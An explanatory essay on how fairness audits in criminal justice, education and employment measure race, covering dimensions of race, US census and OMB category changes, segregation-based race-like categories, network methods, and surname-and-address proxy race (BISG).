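# Measuring Race in Fairness Audits of Criminal Justice, Education and Employment

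## What it means to measure race in a fairness audit

A fairness audit tests whether a system's decisions or errors differ between groups of people. The system may be software that scores defendants on their risk of rearrest, a language model that ranks job applicants, or an entirely human procedure such as a school's rules for suspending pupils. To compare racial groups, the auditor needs each person's race, which in practice is an entry somebody has made in a spreadsheet. Social scientists use the term *operationalisation* for turning an abstract idea such as race into something people can record and count.

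Auditors often accept that column as given. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) argued that this is a mistake. They observed that work on algorithmic fairness treats race as a fixed attribute of a person, like a date of birth. Sociologists see race as a social construction, because law, conquest and political power produced its categories and could have produced others. Race is still real, since people sort each other by it and institutions act on the sorting. But it works differently in different places, and Hanna and colleagues doubted that a measure designed around residential segregation would make sense in the courts, in schools or in employment.

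An auditor has to make three separate decisions: who judges a person's race, which categories they can choose from, and which inequality to measure. A hospital and a police department can use the same list of categories, even though patients choose their own category at the hospital and officers choose it in the police department. Two auditors can also use the same police file to measure different inequalities. One might compare the share of each group that officers arrested, while the other compares the share of each group that a risk score wrongly flagged.

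### Whose judgement counts

Hanna and colleagues use a scheme from the sociologist Wendy Roth. In *The multiple dimensions of race*, Roth (2016) wrote that people experience race as "a number of conflicting dimensions", and that scholars who use the word "race" for all of them are comparing several distinct but correlated variables.

Daniela Reyes, an invented example, lives in New Jersey, and her parents came from the Dominican Republic. If an interviewer asks her race and lets her answer freely, she gives her racial identity, "Dominican". The 2020 census form made her choose from printed boxes, so her self-classified race is Hispanic in one question and "Some other race" in the next. Her observed race is what other people take her to be. A police officer who sees her through a car window judges from appearance that she is Black, while a landlord who has only her surname and her accent on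 the telephone judges from interaction that she is Latina. Daniela believes that most strangers assume she has one Black and one white parent. Roth calls this reflected race, a person's own estimate of how others see them, and it can be wrong. A researcher with a colour chart might record her phenotype, such as her skin tone and hair texture, without assigning a racial category.

Nobody in this story has made an error. Such disagreements also occur in real data. Hanna and colleagues mention health studies, collected by Roth, in which the race people identified as differed from the race in their medical records, an interviewer's classification or the death certificate.

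In a table adapted from Roth, Hanna and colleagues pair each dimension with the outcomes it may be suited to studying.

| Dimension | Usual way of measuring it | Outcomes it may suit |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | Open question | Political mobilisation, voting, attitudes, social networks, assimilation, decisions about where to live |
| Self-classified race | Closed question on a form or survey | Demographic change, births and deaths, rates of disease |
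| Observed race, in general | Interviewer's classification | Discrimination, socioeconomic disparities, residential segregation, criminal justice indicators, health care and other services |
| Observed race, by appearance | Interviewer's classification at first sight | Racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
| Observed race, by interaction | Interviewer's classification after a conversation or survey | Discrimination at work, in housing, or over language and accent |
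| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination, how people come to identify themselves |
| Phenotype | Interviewer's rating, or features such as skin colour and hair | The same outcomes as observed race in general |

The reasoning behind most rows is that a person who discriminates acts on what they perceive. A police officer at Daniela's car window cannot see what race she reported on the census. A disease rate is different because it divides the number of cases by the number of people in the group, and the size of the group has traditionally come from self-reported race.

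Still, the table's pairings are suggestions that surveys can test. The table also lacks separate entries for schooling and for recorded race, the label in an institution's files. Both gaps matter for audits, and recorded race is what most auditors receive. A clerk may have copied it from a form, guessed it on seeing the person or imported it from another agency, so it could belong in almost any row. Hanna and colleagues also dropped racial ancestry, one of Roth's original dimensions, because geneticists and sociologists of science have criticised the use of "race" to describe genetic descent.

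The dimensions of race also affect one another. Hanna and colleagues cite research in which people's racial self-identification changed in response to their arrest records and class position. If an arrest can change how someone later reports their race, then self-reported race recorded after the arrest is partly a product of the system being audited. An audit's definition of race therefore includes when it was recorded.

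### Which categories

Whoever judges a person's race needs a list of categories to choose from. The sociologists Michael Omi and Howard Winant call the activity that produces such lists a *racial project*, an effort both to say what racial identities mean and to distribute resources along racial lines. Hanna and colleagues regard any operationalisation of race as a racial project. The US Naturalization Act of 1790 is an example of a racial project. Congress reserved naturalisation for a "free white person", so arguments over who was white were also arguments over who could become a citizen. Before 1952, litigants could cite Iranians both for and against a claim to whiteness.

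The census has recorded race since 1790, and for a long time the census taker decided each person's race. In 1960, after the 1950 count had missed large numbers of non-white residents and as the civil rights movement pressed for change, the Census Bureau began asking people to classify themselves. The demographer Matthew Snipp called this switch from observed to self-classified race a "fundamental redefinition of race".

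Most lists of racial categories now in use in the United States descend from Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in 1977. OMB wanted agencies to report comparable data, above all for civil rights compliance. According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive set four racial categories (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and two ethnic ones (of Hispanic origin and not of Hispanic origin). For people of mixed background, OMB told agencies to use the category that best matched "the individual's recognition in his community". This rule relied on observed race, although the census had moved toward self-identification in 1960. Corporations, schools and charities also adopted the categories, which is why they appear in so many files outside the federal statistical system.

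OMB's *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997) separated Asians from Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, let people choose more than one race, put more weight on self-identification and kept Hispanic origin as an ethnicity. The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) quotes OMB's description of the categories as a "social–political construct" without an anthropological or scientific basis, and criticizes researchers for still treating them as biological.

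Even when the racial categories stay the same, changes in how a question is worded and coded can greatly change the counts. The number of Americans reporting two or more races rose from 9 million (2.9% of the population) in 2010 to 33.8 million (10.2%) in 2020. The Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of that rise to its own changes in question design, coding and processing, as Contreras (2026) reported in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*. An auditor who compared multiracial applicants across those ten years would be comparing two groups that were classified differently.

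OMB revised the directive again in March 2024. The main reason, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), was that many Latinos, like Daniela, were choosing "Some other race", which left agencies with data too vague to enforce anti-discrimination law. The new standard merges the two questions into one, "What is your race and/or ethnicity?", with "Hispanic or Latino" among the boxes. It also adds a box for "Middle Eastern or North African" and no longer automatically classifies these people as white. Agencies must also collect more detailed subgroups. Some researchers worry that a single question will blur race and ethnicity and make the statistics on Afro-Latinos less informative.

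The change would directly alter audit results. If a firm turns away a disproportionate number of Iranian American applicants, an audit using the 1997 categories counts those rejections as rejections of white applicants, which lowers the white selection rate and makes the gap between white and Black applicants look smaller. An audit using the 2024 categories would show a separate disparity instead.

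The 2024 revision is still the legal standard in late 2026, but not all federal surveys follow it. In September 2025, OMB (2025) confirmed that its provisions "continue to be in effect" but moved the deadline for agencies to convert their forms from March 28, 2029, the date set in OMB (2024), to September 28, 2029. In a second postponement, in March 2026, OMB (2026) gave large agencies until March 28, 2027, to submit their plans for the change. Some agencies have already converted their surveys. In May, however, the Census Bureau announced that its largest survey, the American Community Survey, would keep to the 1997 standards. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) traced this reversal to a little-noticed supplement in the Federal Register. Because both standards are in use, an auditor who combines data from different agencies has to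 check which one each agency followed.

The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), a rule proposed in September, would remove the race and ethnicity questions from the 2030 census. The Bureau argues that the Constitution requires a count for dividing up seats in Congress, that such a count should be "colorblind", and that race is immaterial to it. It also expects a shorter form to raise the response rate. Opponents reply that everyone else uses the census as the benchmark for their own figures. The American Community Survey would keep its race questions, but Terri Ann Lowenthal, once staff director of the House subcommittee that oversaw the census, says in Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026) that the survey's data are not detailed enough to enforce civil rights law. The campaign group Hands Off Our Census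 (2026) counted 149,928 public comments by the time the comment period closed on November 2. The rule was still a proposal in November, and the Bureau must send Congress its list of census topics by April 1, 2027.

Under the plan, the Bureau could still produce racial statistics from government records, as it already does in some of its work, but Contreras notes that the Bureau has not said whether records would replace people's own answers in 2030. If they did, the national benchmark would move from self-classified race to recorded race, reversing much of what the Bureau did in 1960. Employment auditors could also lose the reports on race and sex in the workforce that employers send to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces job discrimination law. *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026) describes a proposal to end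 these reports, which cover roughly 50 million workers.

### Which inequality

Clair and Denis (2015) distinguish racial discrimination, the unequal treatment of racial groups, from racial inequality, which is unequal outcomes in income, schooling or health. They add that present-day racism is not always the immediate cause of either. Lawyers and sociologists further divide discrimination into differential treatment, such as rejecting an applicant for being Black, and disparate impact, which can result from applying the same rule to everyone. For example, an employer who requires applicants to live within five miles of a mostly white suburb may disproportionately exclude Black applicants without considering race.

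Sociologists explain why equal rules so regularly give unequal results with theories of racial domination as a system, in which the ordinary running of institutions keeps some groups above others. In one of the best-known versions, *Rethinking Racism*, Bonilla-Silva (1997) describes a racialised social system, a society whose economic, political, social and ideological life is "partially structured by the placement of actors in racial categories". On this view, a person's racial category puts them in a position with better or worse access to jobs, safety and standing. Bonilla-Silva concluded that researchers should spend less time on people's racial attitudes. A recent revision, *Rethinking racism again* (Bonilla-Silva, 2026), puts still less weight on highly racist individuals and more on habit and on what other people do or fail to do.

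Desmond and Emirbayer (2009) share the theory's general outlook, but in *What is Racial Domination* they object that accounts of this type overlook how people themselves create, reproduce and resist racial classifications. They also point out that official categories need not match how people recognise one another day to day. The objection has some force for measurement. If being placed in a category causes the harm, an auditor has to ask who placed the person there, and an official list of categories does not show that.

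Other sociological work treats housing, schooling, employment, credit and criminal justice as parts of a single system of discrimination, in which a disparity in one contributes to disparities in the others. The system as a whole also shapes culture, including whether people notice racial disparities and how they explain them. Suppose a child grows up in a segregated district, attends a poorly funded school and leaves with weaker grades. Ten years later, a firm rejects her because her grades fall below a threshold it applies to everyone. An auditor who compares only applicants with equal grades will find nothing wrong at the firm. That finding is correct as far as it goes, but the comparison ignores how housing and schooling affected the grades.

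This is in tension with the advice of Hanna and colleagues, who grant that domains, meaning areas of institutional decision-making, are connected but recommend measuring race differently in each. With one definition throughout, an auditor can follow the same group from school to court to workplace, but will measure it badly in some of those settings. If the definition is fitted to each domain, the separate results may be sound but impossible to combine, because the people whom teachers see as Black and the people who tick "Black" on a job application are overlapping but different groups.

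Within a single domain, auditors mostly compare rates. *Equal selection rates* means that the same share of each group gets a given decision, such as a job offer or a high-risk flag. Auditors often express the gap as an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. The *false positive rate* is the share of people the system flagged among those who did not go on to have the predicted outcome.

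These measures can give different results for the same system. For example, a tool might flag 40 out of 100 people in each of two groups as likely to be rearrested, so that the selection rates are equal. In group A, police later rearrest 50 people, 30 of whom the tool had flagged. The other 10 flags fell on the 50 people who were not rearrested, a false positive rate of 20%. In group B, police rearrest 20 people, 16 of whom the tool had flagged. The other 24 flags fell on the 80 people who were not rearrested, a false positive rate of 30%. The tool would pass an audit that compared selection rates, but an audit that compared false positive rates would find that group B's rate was 1.5 times group A's.

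Both would be relying on the race column, which raises the question of *construct validity*, or how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to represent. A perfectly consistent measure can still lack it. The National Academies give a medical example. Pulse oximeters, the clips that read blood oxygen through the skin, gave inaccurate readings for many patients with darker skin, and a University of Michigan study found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Racial category was enough to expose the problem. But the device responds to skin tone, so anyone who wants to know which patients are at risk, or whether a new model has fixed the fault, needs to measure phenotype.

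The same mismatch can change the size of a gap. Suppose 200 people apply for a job, and 100 classify themselves as Black and 100 as white. The interviewers see 20 of the self-classified Black applicants as white. They select half of everyone they see as white and 30% of everyone they see as Black, so the impact ratio by observed race is 30% divided by 50%, or 0.60. By self-classified race, 34 of the 100 Black applicants are selected (24 of the 80 seen as Black and 10 of the 20 seen as white), compared with 50 of the 100 white applicants, and the ratio rises to 0.68. The interviewers' decisions are the same in both calculations, but the second ratio captures less of the discrimination because it counts 20 applicants whom the interviewers treated as white as Black.

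Observed race can also be the worse measure. If the firm selected on grades, without interviews, and those 20 applicants had gone to the same underfunded schools as the other 80, an auditor who sorted people by a stranger's impression of their faces would understate the gap.

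## Grouping people by residential segregation

Every measure of race described so far needs someone to put people into racial categories. To avoid this, Benthall and Haynes (2019) proposed in *Racial categories in machine learning* that an algorithm detect patterns of residential segregation and group people by those patterns, without using racial labels. These *race-like categories* would then replace race when someone checks a system for fairness or tries to correct it.

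The proposal is meant to avoid problems that arise whether or not a model uses race. Suppose a bank deletes race from its lending model's training data. The model still has applicants' addresses and savings, which differ by race because of past segregation, so it may continue to refuse Black applicants more often. If the bank keeps race in the data to correct the gap, it relies on categories that Benthall and Haynes consider unequal by definition, because the United States created them to rank people. They also think that using these categories, even for anti-racist purposes, helps to *reify* race, which means treating a political category as a natural property of a person.

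The first half of the dilemma is widely accepted in research on algorithmic fairness, since other columns still carry information about a column that has been deleted. The second half rests mainly on social theory. Nobody has measured how much a fairness correction strengthens people's belief in racial categories, and Benthall and Haynes call the effect of their design on racial politics a hypothesis that would need a long-term study.

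Benthall and Haynes focus on segregation because they think it helps perpetuate racial categories. In their account, institutions and individuals assign people to racial categories, then sort them by category into different neighbourhoods, schools and social circles. The separated groups get different opportunities and end up with different incomes and educations. People then take these differences as evidence that the categories are real, and assign the next generation to them. Benthall and Haynes concede that this cycle is an oversimplification. But if their account is roughly right, a system could weaken the cycle by treating separated groups alike, regardless of their racial labels.

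### The dissimilarity index

The most common measure of residential segregation is the *dissimilarity index*, or D. It is the share of either group that would have to move for both groups to have the same distribution across areas. For white and Black residents the formula is:

D = ½ × Σ |wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B|

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of white and Black residents in area i, and W and B are the totals for the whole city. In an invented city with four areas, the calculation looks like this:

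| Area | Share of the city's white residents | Share of the city's Black residents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The differences add up to 1.2, and D is half of that, or 0.6. If the city has 1,000 white and 1,000 Black residents, 600 Black residents would have to move from areas 3 and 4 to areas 1 and 2 to match the white distribution. D would be 0 if the two distributions were the same and 1 if no area had residents from both groups.

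Sociologists often criticise D because it depends on where the boundaries run. If the city merged areas 1 and 3 into one district and areas 2 and 4 into another, each district would contain half of each group, and D would fall from 0.6 to 0 without anyone moving. Benthall and Haynes mention this problem but set it aside. Their objection is that someone has to decide who is white and who is Black before anyone can calculate D.

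### Finding groups without racial labels

Their alternative uses *principal component analysis*, a standard technique for summarising many columns of data in a few. The first principal component is the weighted combination of columns that varies most from row to row. The method has five steps:

1. Describe each person with a list of ones and zeros for features related to phenotype (perhaps taken from photographs), social class and national origin.
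2. Add up the lists of all the people who live in an area, and rescale the totals so that large and small areas are comparable.
3. Put the areas into a table, one row each, and calculate the first principal component.
4. Apply the component's weights to each person's own features, which gives that person a score.
5. Choose a threshold and split people into those above it and those below it.

A feature that is equally common in every area cannot contribute to the component. If darker-skinned people live mostly in some areas and lighter-skinned people in others, skin tone will vary widely between areas and get a large weight. The resulting groups might then look much like "Black" and "white", even though nobody used those categories as inputs.

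But people also live apart by income, and the method treats all kinds of separation alike. In an example with the same four areas of 500 residents each, areas 1 and 3 are poor. For simplicity, all the Black residents have darker skin and all the white residents have lighter skin.

| Area | Residents with darker skin | Residents with low incomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% |
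| 4 | 80% | 10% |

In every area, the share of people with darker skin is 30 percentage points above or below its average of 50%, so its variance is 0.3², or 0.09. The share with low incomes is 40 points above or below its average, so its variance is 0.16. Because the two features are uncorrelated across the areas and income varies more, the first principal component is income alone, and the method sorts the city into poor people and everyone else. If Black and white residents of the same area are equally likely to be poor, each group contains 500 Black and 500 white people. The race-like categories are then unrelated to race, even though the city's racial D is still 0.6.

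A small change in the data reverses the result. Suppose the auditor adds a column for African ancestry that is identical to the column for skin tone. Each has a variance of 0.09, so their combined variance is 0.18, which is more than the 0.16 for income. The first component now follows skin tone and ancestry, and the groups are exactly the Black and white residents. The city is the same, but the auditor has recorded one difference twice. Choosing the columns therefore in effect chooses the groups, which weakens the claim that the categories come from the data rather than from somebody's idea of race.

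Benthall and Haynes had not implemented or tested the method, and they thought its components might not match recognised racial categories. They suggested checking this by collecting racial labels for a population and comparing them with the components. If the match were poor, critics could argue that the method did not address racial inequality. But they also thought an unexpected group could be a discovery, because it might point to discrimination that political institutions had not yet recognised. Both readings are reasonable, but an auditor needs some way to choose between them. In the invented city, the method detected that rich and poor people live apart, which is worth knowing, but a civil rights auditor would be wrong to report it as a finding about race.

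The later components might help, since Benthall and Haynes say they would reflect other elements of racial segregation. In the example, the second component is skin tone. But an auditor has to compare the components with racial labels, or with a prior idea of what race looks like, to know which one corresponds to race.

The method also needs a lot of personal information. A later essay for general readers, Public Books' *Understanding Race with AI*, restates the proposal under the name "quasi-racial categories" and adds language to the list of features. It assumes that institutions have regularly updated data on each person's appearance, ancestry, language and class. Appearance might come from facial analysis of a driver's licence photograph, and ancestry from a genealogical database. The essay defends this by arguing that fairness requires more data, and that the data could capture differences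 that racial categories miss. Still, many people who would tick a box for race might object to an employer using facial analysis software to measure their skin.

### Why Hanna and colleagues rejected the solution

Hanna and colleagues agreed with most of the diagnosis but disagreed about replacing race. They accepted that researchers should be as sceptical of racial statistics as of the algorithms they judge with those statistics. They also liked the idea of fitting a measure to a particular inequality, in this case segregation.

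They argued that replacing race with a new set of groups "sidesteps the problem" because people and institutions still sort by race. An employer who dislikes Black applicants rejects them because of their perceived race, not their score on a principal component. If the auditor's groups differ from the ones the employer sees, the audit can miss the discrimination, even if those groups describe the housing market well.

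This does not rule out race-like categories everywhere. Benthall and Haynes wanted groups that could adapt to a local population and to changes over time, so that a system would not apply one country's categories where they make no sense. In *Position: The Categorization of Race in ML is a Flawed Premise*, Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025) criticise machine learning researchers for using American racial taxonomies in places such as Europe, where race categories are less common. They also call for research that moves beyond categorical variables altogether. Race-like categories would address the first criticism but not the second, because the threshold in the final step would still turn a range of scores into a category.

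Hanna and colleagues also warned that people will interpret race-like measures as race. They pointed to genetic ancestry tests, whose customers read the results as their race even though genomics researchers tell them not to. Benthall and Haynes describe a similar case. Facebook once let advertisers target people by "ethnic affinity", which it estimated from the pages and posts they engaged with. Facebook did not ask users their race and insisted that ethnic affinity was different, but ProPublica found that advertisers could use the feature to exclude people from housing advertisements by race, which the Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids. Facebook withdrew the feature. A grouping can therefore be used to discriminate by race even if it isn't labeled as race, and a bank or landlord could misuse the output of a segregation algorithm in the same way.

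Another objection applies to any classification. Hanna and colleagues ask who is classifying people and for what purpose. They cite J. Khadijah Abdurahman's argument that researchers should question the caging of human beings before they debate how to define the groups in a prison algorithm. Removing racial labels does not answer this objection, because someone still chooses the features, draws the area boundaries and decides what to do with the groups.

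### Is a segregation measure "illegible" elsewhere?

The most important objection for audits comes from Hanna and colleagues, who wrote that a metric based on spatial segregation "may appear illegible to analyses pertaining to other racialized institutions", such as courts, schools and workplaces.

Suppose that police in the invented city stop 100 of the 1,000 white residents and 100 of the 1,000 Black residents in a year. If they stopped 300 Black residents instead, the Black stop rate would be three times the white rate, but D would still be 0.6 because its formula uses only addresses. An auditor therefore could not tell from D alone whether police stopped the two groups at different rates.

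This does not settle the matter, because Benthall and Haynes proposed to find groups and then compare how a system treats them, not to read police discrimination from D. An auditor could count stops for each race-like group, but the result would depend on what the component had captured. If it follows skin tone and ancestry, the groups' stop rates are 30% and 10%, and the audit shows the full threefold disparity. If it follows income, each group is half Black and half white. As long as police stop Black residents at the same rate whatever their income, both groups then have a stop rate of 20%, and the audit shows no disparity.

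Segregation can also cause a disparity directly, if an institution treats people differently by area. Suppose police stop 30% of residents in areas 3 and 4 and 10% in areas 1 and 2, regardless of race. Across the city they then stop 26% of Black residents and 14% of white residents. This gap of 12 percentage points is D multiplied by the 20-point difference between the areas' stop rates, so it would be 0 if D were 0. In this case a measure of residential segregation explains a good deal about policing, but it can't show whether an officer treats two people on the same street differently.

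Real cities also vary widely at similar levels of segregation. Siegel, Rieders and colleagues (2023), in *Using a Latent Variable Method to Develop a Composite, Multidimensional Measure*, collected several indicators for 776 US cities. They calculated D from census blocks, on a scale from 0 to 100, and compared Black and white residents on jailing, schooling and work. Five cities with a D close to 60 look like this:

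| City | D | Black rate of jailing ÷ white rate | Black share without a high school degree ÷ white share | White share in managerial jobs ÷ Black share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macon, Mississippi | 59.9 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Clayton, Missouri | 60.0 | 17.5 | 16.3 | 1.2 |
| Shaker Heights, Ohio | 60.6 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| San Francisco, California | 62.1 | 15.6 | 7.1 | 1.7 |
| Columbus, Mississippi | 63.2 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

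San Francisco and Columbus have nearly the same dissimilarity index (D), a measure of residential segregation. In San Francisco the Black jailing rate was almost 16 times the white rate, while in Columbus the two rates were about equal. The racial gap in managerial jobs, however, was larger in Columbus. Residential segregation is therefore a poor guide to how these cities compare on either disparity.

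The comparison has weaknesses. The D values are from 2020 and the jailing rates are from 2010, and a city's jail may hold people from outside the city. More importantly, all five cities are among the 25 with the highest combined scores for structural racism, which is what public health researchers call inequalities that reinforce each other across institutions. A city with a small gap on one indicator needed a large gap on another to make the list, so these five cities make the indicators look less related than they are nationwide.

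Some evidence suggests that they are related. *Measuring Structural Racism and Its Association with Racial Disparities in Firearm Homicide* (Siegel, Rieders and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of 1,181 counties, tested a model in which segregation, jailing, education, unemployment and economic mobility all reflect one underlying factor. The model fitted the data well. Counties with higher scores on this factor also had larger Black-white disparities in firearm homicide, with a correlation of 0.66 in the 395 counties that had enough data. The corresponding correlation in the city study was only 0.24.

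D alone can work fairly well in such studies. Siegel and colleagues note that an earlier city-level study by Wong and colleagues used only D and found that an increase of one standard deviation was associated with a 20% larger Black-white disparity in firearm homicide. Their own combined score, with six indicators, gave almost the same figure. So "illegible" is too strong if it means that researchers can learn nothing about other institutions from residential segregation. But a correlation across hundreds of cities is not enough for an audit, because the auditor wants to know what one police department or one employer did.

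*What Structural Racism Is (or Is Not) and How to Measure It*, a public health paper, takes a similar view. It treats residential segregation as a measure of racism within one institution, and criticises researchers who use it to represent the whole system. It proposes measuring several institutions together, including how they interact. Hanna and colleagues instead advise measuring race separately in each domain, but both approaches require data from the domain under study. Public Books presents the segregation-based categories as a basis for fairer systems in employment, education and criminal justice, but does not address the objection that race may work differently in each.

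### Using social networks instead of neighbourhoods

The best reply to the charge of illegibility is already in the 2019 paper. Benthall and Haynes sketched a version of their analysis for social networks, although Hanna and colleagues wrote that they had restricted it to spatial segregation. This version uses ties between people, so an auditor could use friendships between classmates in a school or working relationships between colleagues in a firm. Such data would come from the domain under audit and would also capture separation that addresses don't show, such as when pupils from one neighbourhood attend the same school but sit in different classrooms.

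The network counterpart of D is the *assortativity coefficient*, r, which measures how far ties stay within groups:

r = (Σ eᵢᵢ − Σ aᵢbᵢ) / (1 − Σ aᵢbᵢ)

The first sum is the share of ties that connect members of the same group. The second is the share expected by chance, given how many ties each group has. For example, if two groups of pupils have the same number of friendships, half the friendships would be within a group by chance. If the actual share is 80%, r is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A value of 0 means the share of friendships within groups is what chance would produce, and a value of 1 means every friendship is within a group.

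This formula also requires labels, so Benthall and Haynes adapted their earlier method. For each pair of connected people, they would add the two lists of features together. They would then find the first principal component across all the pairs, score each person and apply a threshold as before.

This version can miss even complete segregation, a flaw that the neighbourhood version largely avoids. In a hypothetical school, every pupil has the same number of friends. Half the pupils come from low-income families, and friendships don't depend on income. A tenth of the pupils have darker skin, are no more or less likely to be poor, and are friends only with each other. When the two lists are added, the income total for a pair of friends is 0, 1 or 2, with a variance of 0.5. The skin tone total is 2 for a tenth of the pairs and 0 for the rest, with a variance of 0.36. The first component therefore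 reflects income, although the school isn't segregated by income, and misses the complete segregation by skin tone.

This happens because a pair contains only two people, so a common feature varies from pair to pair by chance. In a neighbourhood of several hundred residents, most of this variation averages out. Benthall and Haynes recommended calculating r for whatever groups the method finds. In this school r would be about 0, from which the auditor should recognise that something has gone wrong.

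Computer scientists Liu, Do and colleagues (2023) have since built and tested a different method that uses networks for a similar purpose. Their paper, *Group fairness without demographics using social networks*, does not cite Benthall and Haynes, but it also starts from *homophily*, the tendency of similar people to form ties. Their method goes further by never dividing people into groups. It estimates how similar each pair of people is from their positions in the network. It then replaces each person's outcome with an average over the whole population, weighted toward people similar to them, and measures the inequality among these averages. If people were completely similar to everyone in their own group and completely dissimilar to everyone else, the result would equal the ordinary measure of inequality between groups.

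Liu and colleagues had good reason to avoid discrete groups. In one experiment, they chose which members of a network should receive information first so that it would spread fairly. A rival method that first divided the network into communities produced very high inequality among political blogs, because it wrongly treated small, disconnected clusters as important groups. Benthall and Haynes's proposed threshold could create similar problems, since people just above and just below it may hardly differ.

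The method of Liu and colleagues still cannot identify which attribute has shaped a network, which is a more general form of the income problem from the invented city. They calculated how much this can distort the result in a simplified case with two groups of equal size, where half of all people get a favourable outcome. Suppose 75% of one group and 25% of the other get it, which is an inequality of 0.25 on their scale. If other attributes, such as class, shape the similarity scores as strongly as group membership does, their formula guarantees only that the measured inequality lies between about 0.06 and 0.44. Even if the two groups have exactly equal outcomes, the measured inequality could be as high as 0.25.

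The researchers tested the method on four real networks. The method calculated similarity from the ties alone, but they used the true labels to set up some tests, choose the method's settings in the information experiment and check the results. The results depended heavily on whether ties followed the attribute being studied.

| Network | Attribute | r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political blogs | Party | 0.81 | Inequality fell from 0.85 to 0.04 after the method changed 32% of decisions |
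| Emails at a European research institution | Department | 0.72 | Inequality fell from 2.45 to 0.09 after the method changed 29% of decisions |
| Last.fm users in Asia | Country | 0.90 | Better trade-off than equalising individual users, worse than using the true labels |
| Deezer users in Europe | Gender | 0.02 | No better than equalising individual users |

For the first two networks, Liu and colleagues started from an artificial situation in which only certain groups received the favourable decision, so the large reductions came from an extreme starting point. For the two music services, they tested how well the method could balance recommendations across groups while still giving users what they liked. Deezer's users had few ties, and those ties were almost unrelated to gender, so the network held no useful information about gender.

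None of the four tests involved race, so it is unclear how the method would perform in a school or a firm. There is some reason for optimism. Liu and colleagues cite research that found race and ethnicity to be the strongest source of homophily in people's personal networks, ahead of age, religion, education, occupation and gender. They caution that this varies between networks, and an auditor without racial labels cannot check it directly.

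A network that divides cleanly by race would still leave out many of the people who make decisions. Daniela Reyes, the invented New Jersey resident from the previous section, might have mostly Dominican friends and colleagues, so a network method would group her with other Latinos. But the police officer who looks through her car window has no tie to any of them and treats her as Black. A map of a firm's working relationships includes only the people the firm hired, so it omits the applicants it rejected, whom a hiring audit most needs to count.

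A teacher who suspends a pupil acts on a judgement about that pupil, which may have little to do with friendships among classmates. The school could suspend two groups equally, or one three times as often as the other, while the friendship measure r stayed at 0.6, just as the police could change their behaviour while the residential measure D stayed the same. To compare suspension rates, an auditor would need the suspension records and would have to decide whose view of the pupils' race to use.

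Benthall and Haynes also recommended that every racial label in a dataset carry a note of who assigned it, when, and under what circumstances. These notes would help with that decision and require no new algorithm. An auditor could use them to tell whether "Black" in a file recorded a police officer's impression or the person's own answer. Most institutions' files do not include such notes.

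## Race inferred from surname and address

Many institutions have no racial labels. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders to discriminate by race, but its rules generally bar them from collecting applicants' race for non-mortgage loans. To check such lenders, auditors use *proxy race*, which is race inferred from other data, usually surname and address. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

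BISG is a good test of Hanna and colleagues' doubts about segregation-based measures, because it depends on segregation and people already use it far outside housing. Health researchers developed it in the late 2000s to study unequal care. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, used it in a case against Ally Bank over car loan pricing that ended in a $98 million settlement. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York have since considered using inferred race to test insurers, and researchers have applied BISG to federal tax records.

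### How the method works

The Census Bureau publishes a table of common surnames with the racial breakdown of the people who have each one. BISG takes a person's surname from this table and adjusts the breakdown for where they live. The probability that someone with surname s in area g belongs to group r is:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of group r that lives in area g. The denominator sums over all the groups so that the probabilities add up to 1.

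Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White. One of them lives in an area that has 0.02% of the country's Black residents and 0.005% of its White residents. Multiplying the surname share by the area share gives 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.0001 for Black and 0.5 × 0.00005 = 0.000025 for White. The probability that this person is Black is the first product divided by the sum of the two, or 0.0001 / 0.000125 = 0.8.

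If the same share of each group lived in the area, the address would add no information and the probability would stay at 0.5. This would be true of every address if the country's dissimilarity index were 0. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) write in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that BISG "leverages residential racial segregation".

The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This is only roughly true, because relatives who share a surname often live near each other, and broad racial categories include smaller groups that live in different places. McCartan and colleagues give the example of an Asian American named Gupta, who is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. A common variant, BIFSG, adds first names and needs a similar assumption about them.

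The newest variant, *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026), also relies on uneven settlement. It replaces the census surname table with lists of typical names for each group, which a language model can write. The lists alone are a poor guide. "Lee" was on the list of Asian surnames, but most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black. The method therefore sorts similar names into clusters and compares how common each cluster is in different areas. If a cluster is more common where the census shows more Asian residents, the method infers that Asian residents often have those names. This would be impossible if every area had the same racial mix. The method was about as accurate as ordinary BISG, and it also worked on religious sects in Lebanon, where no table of names by sect exists.

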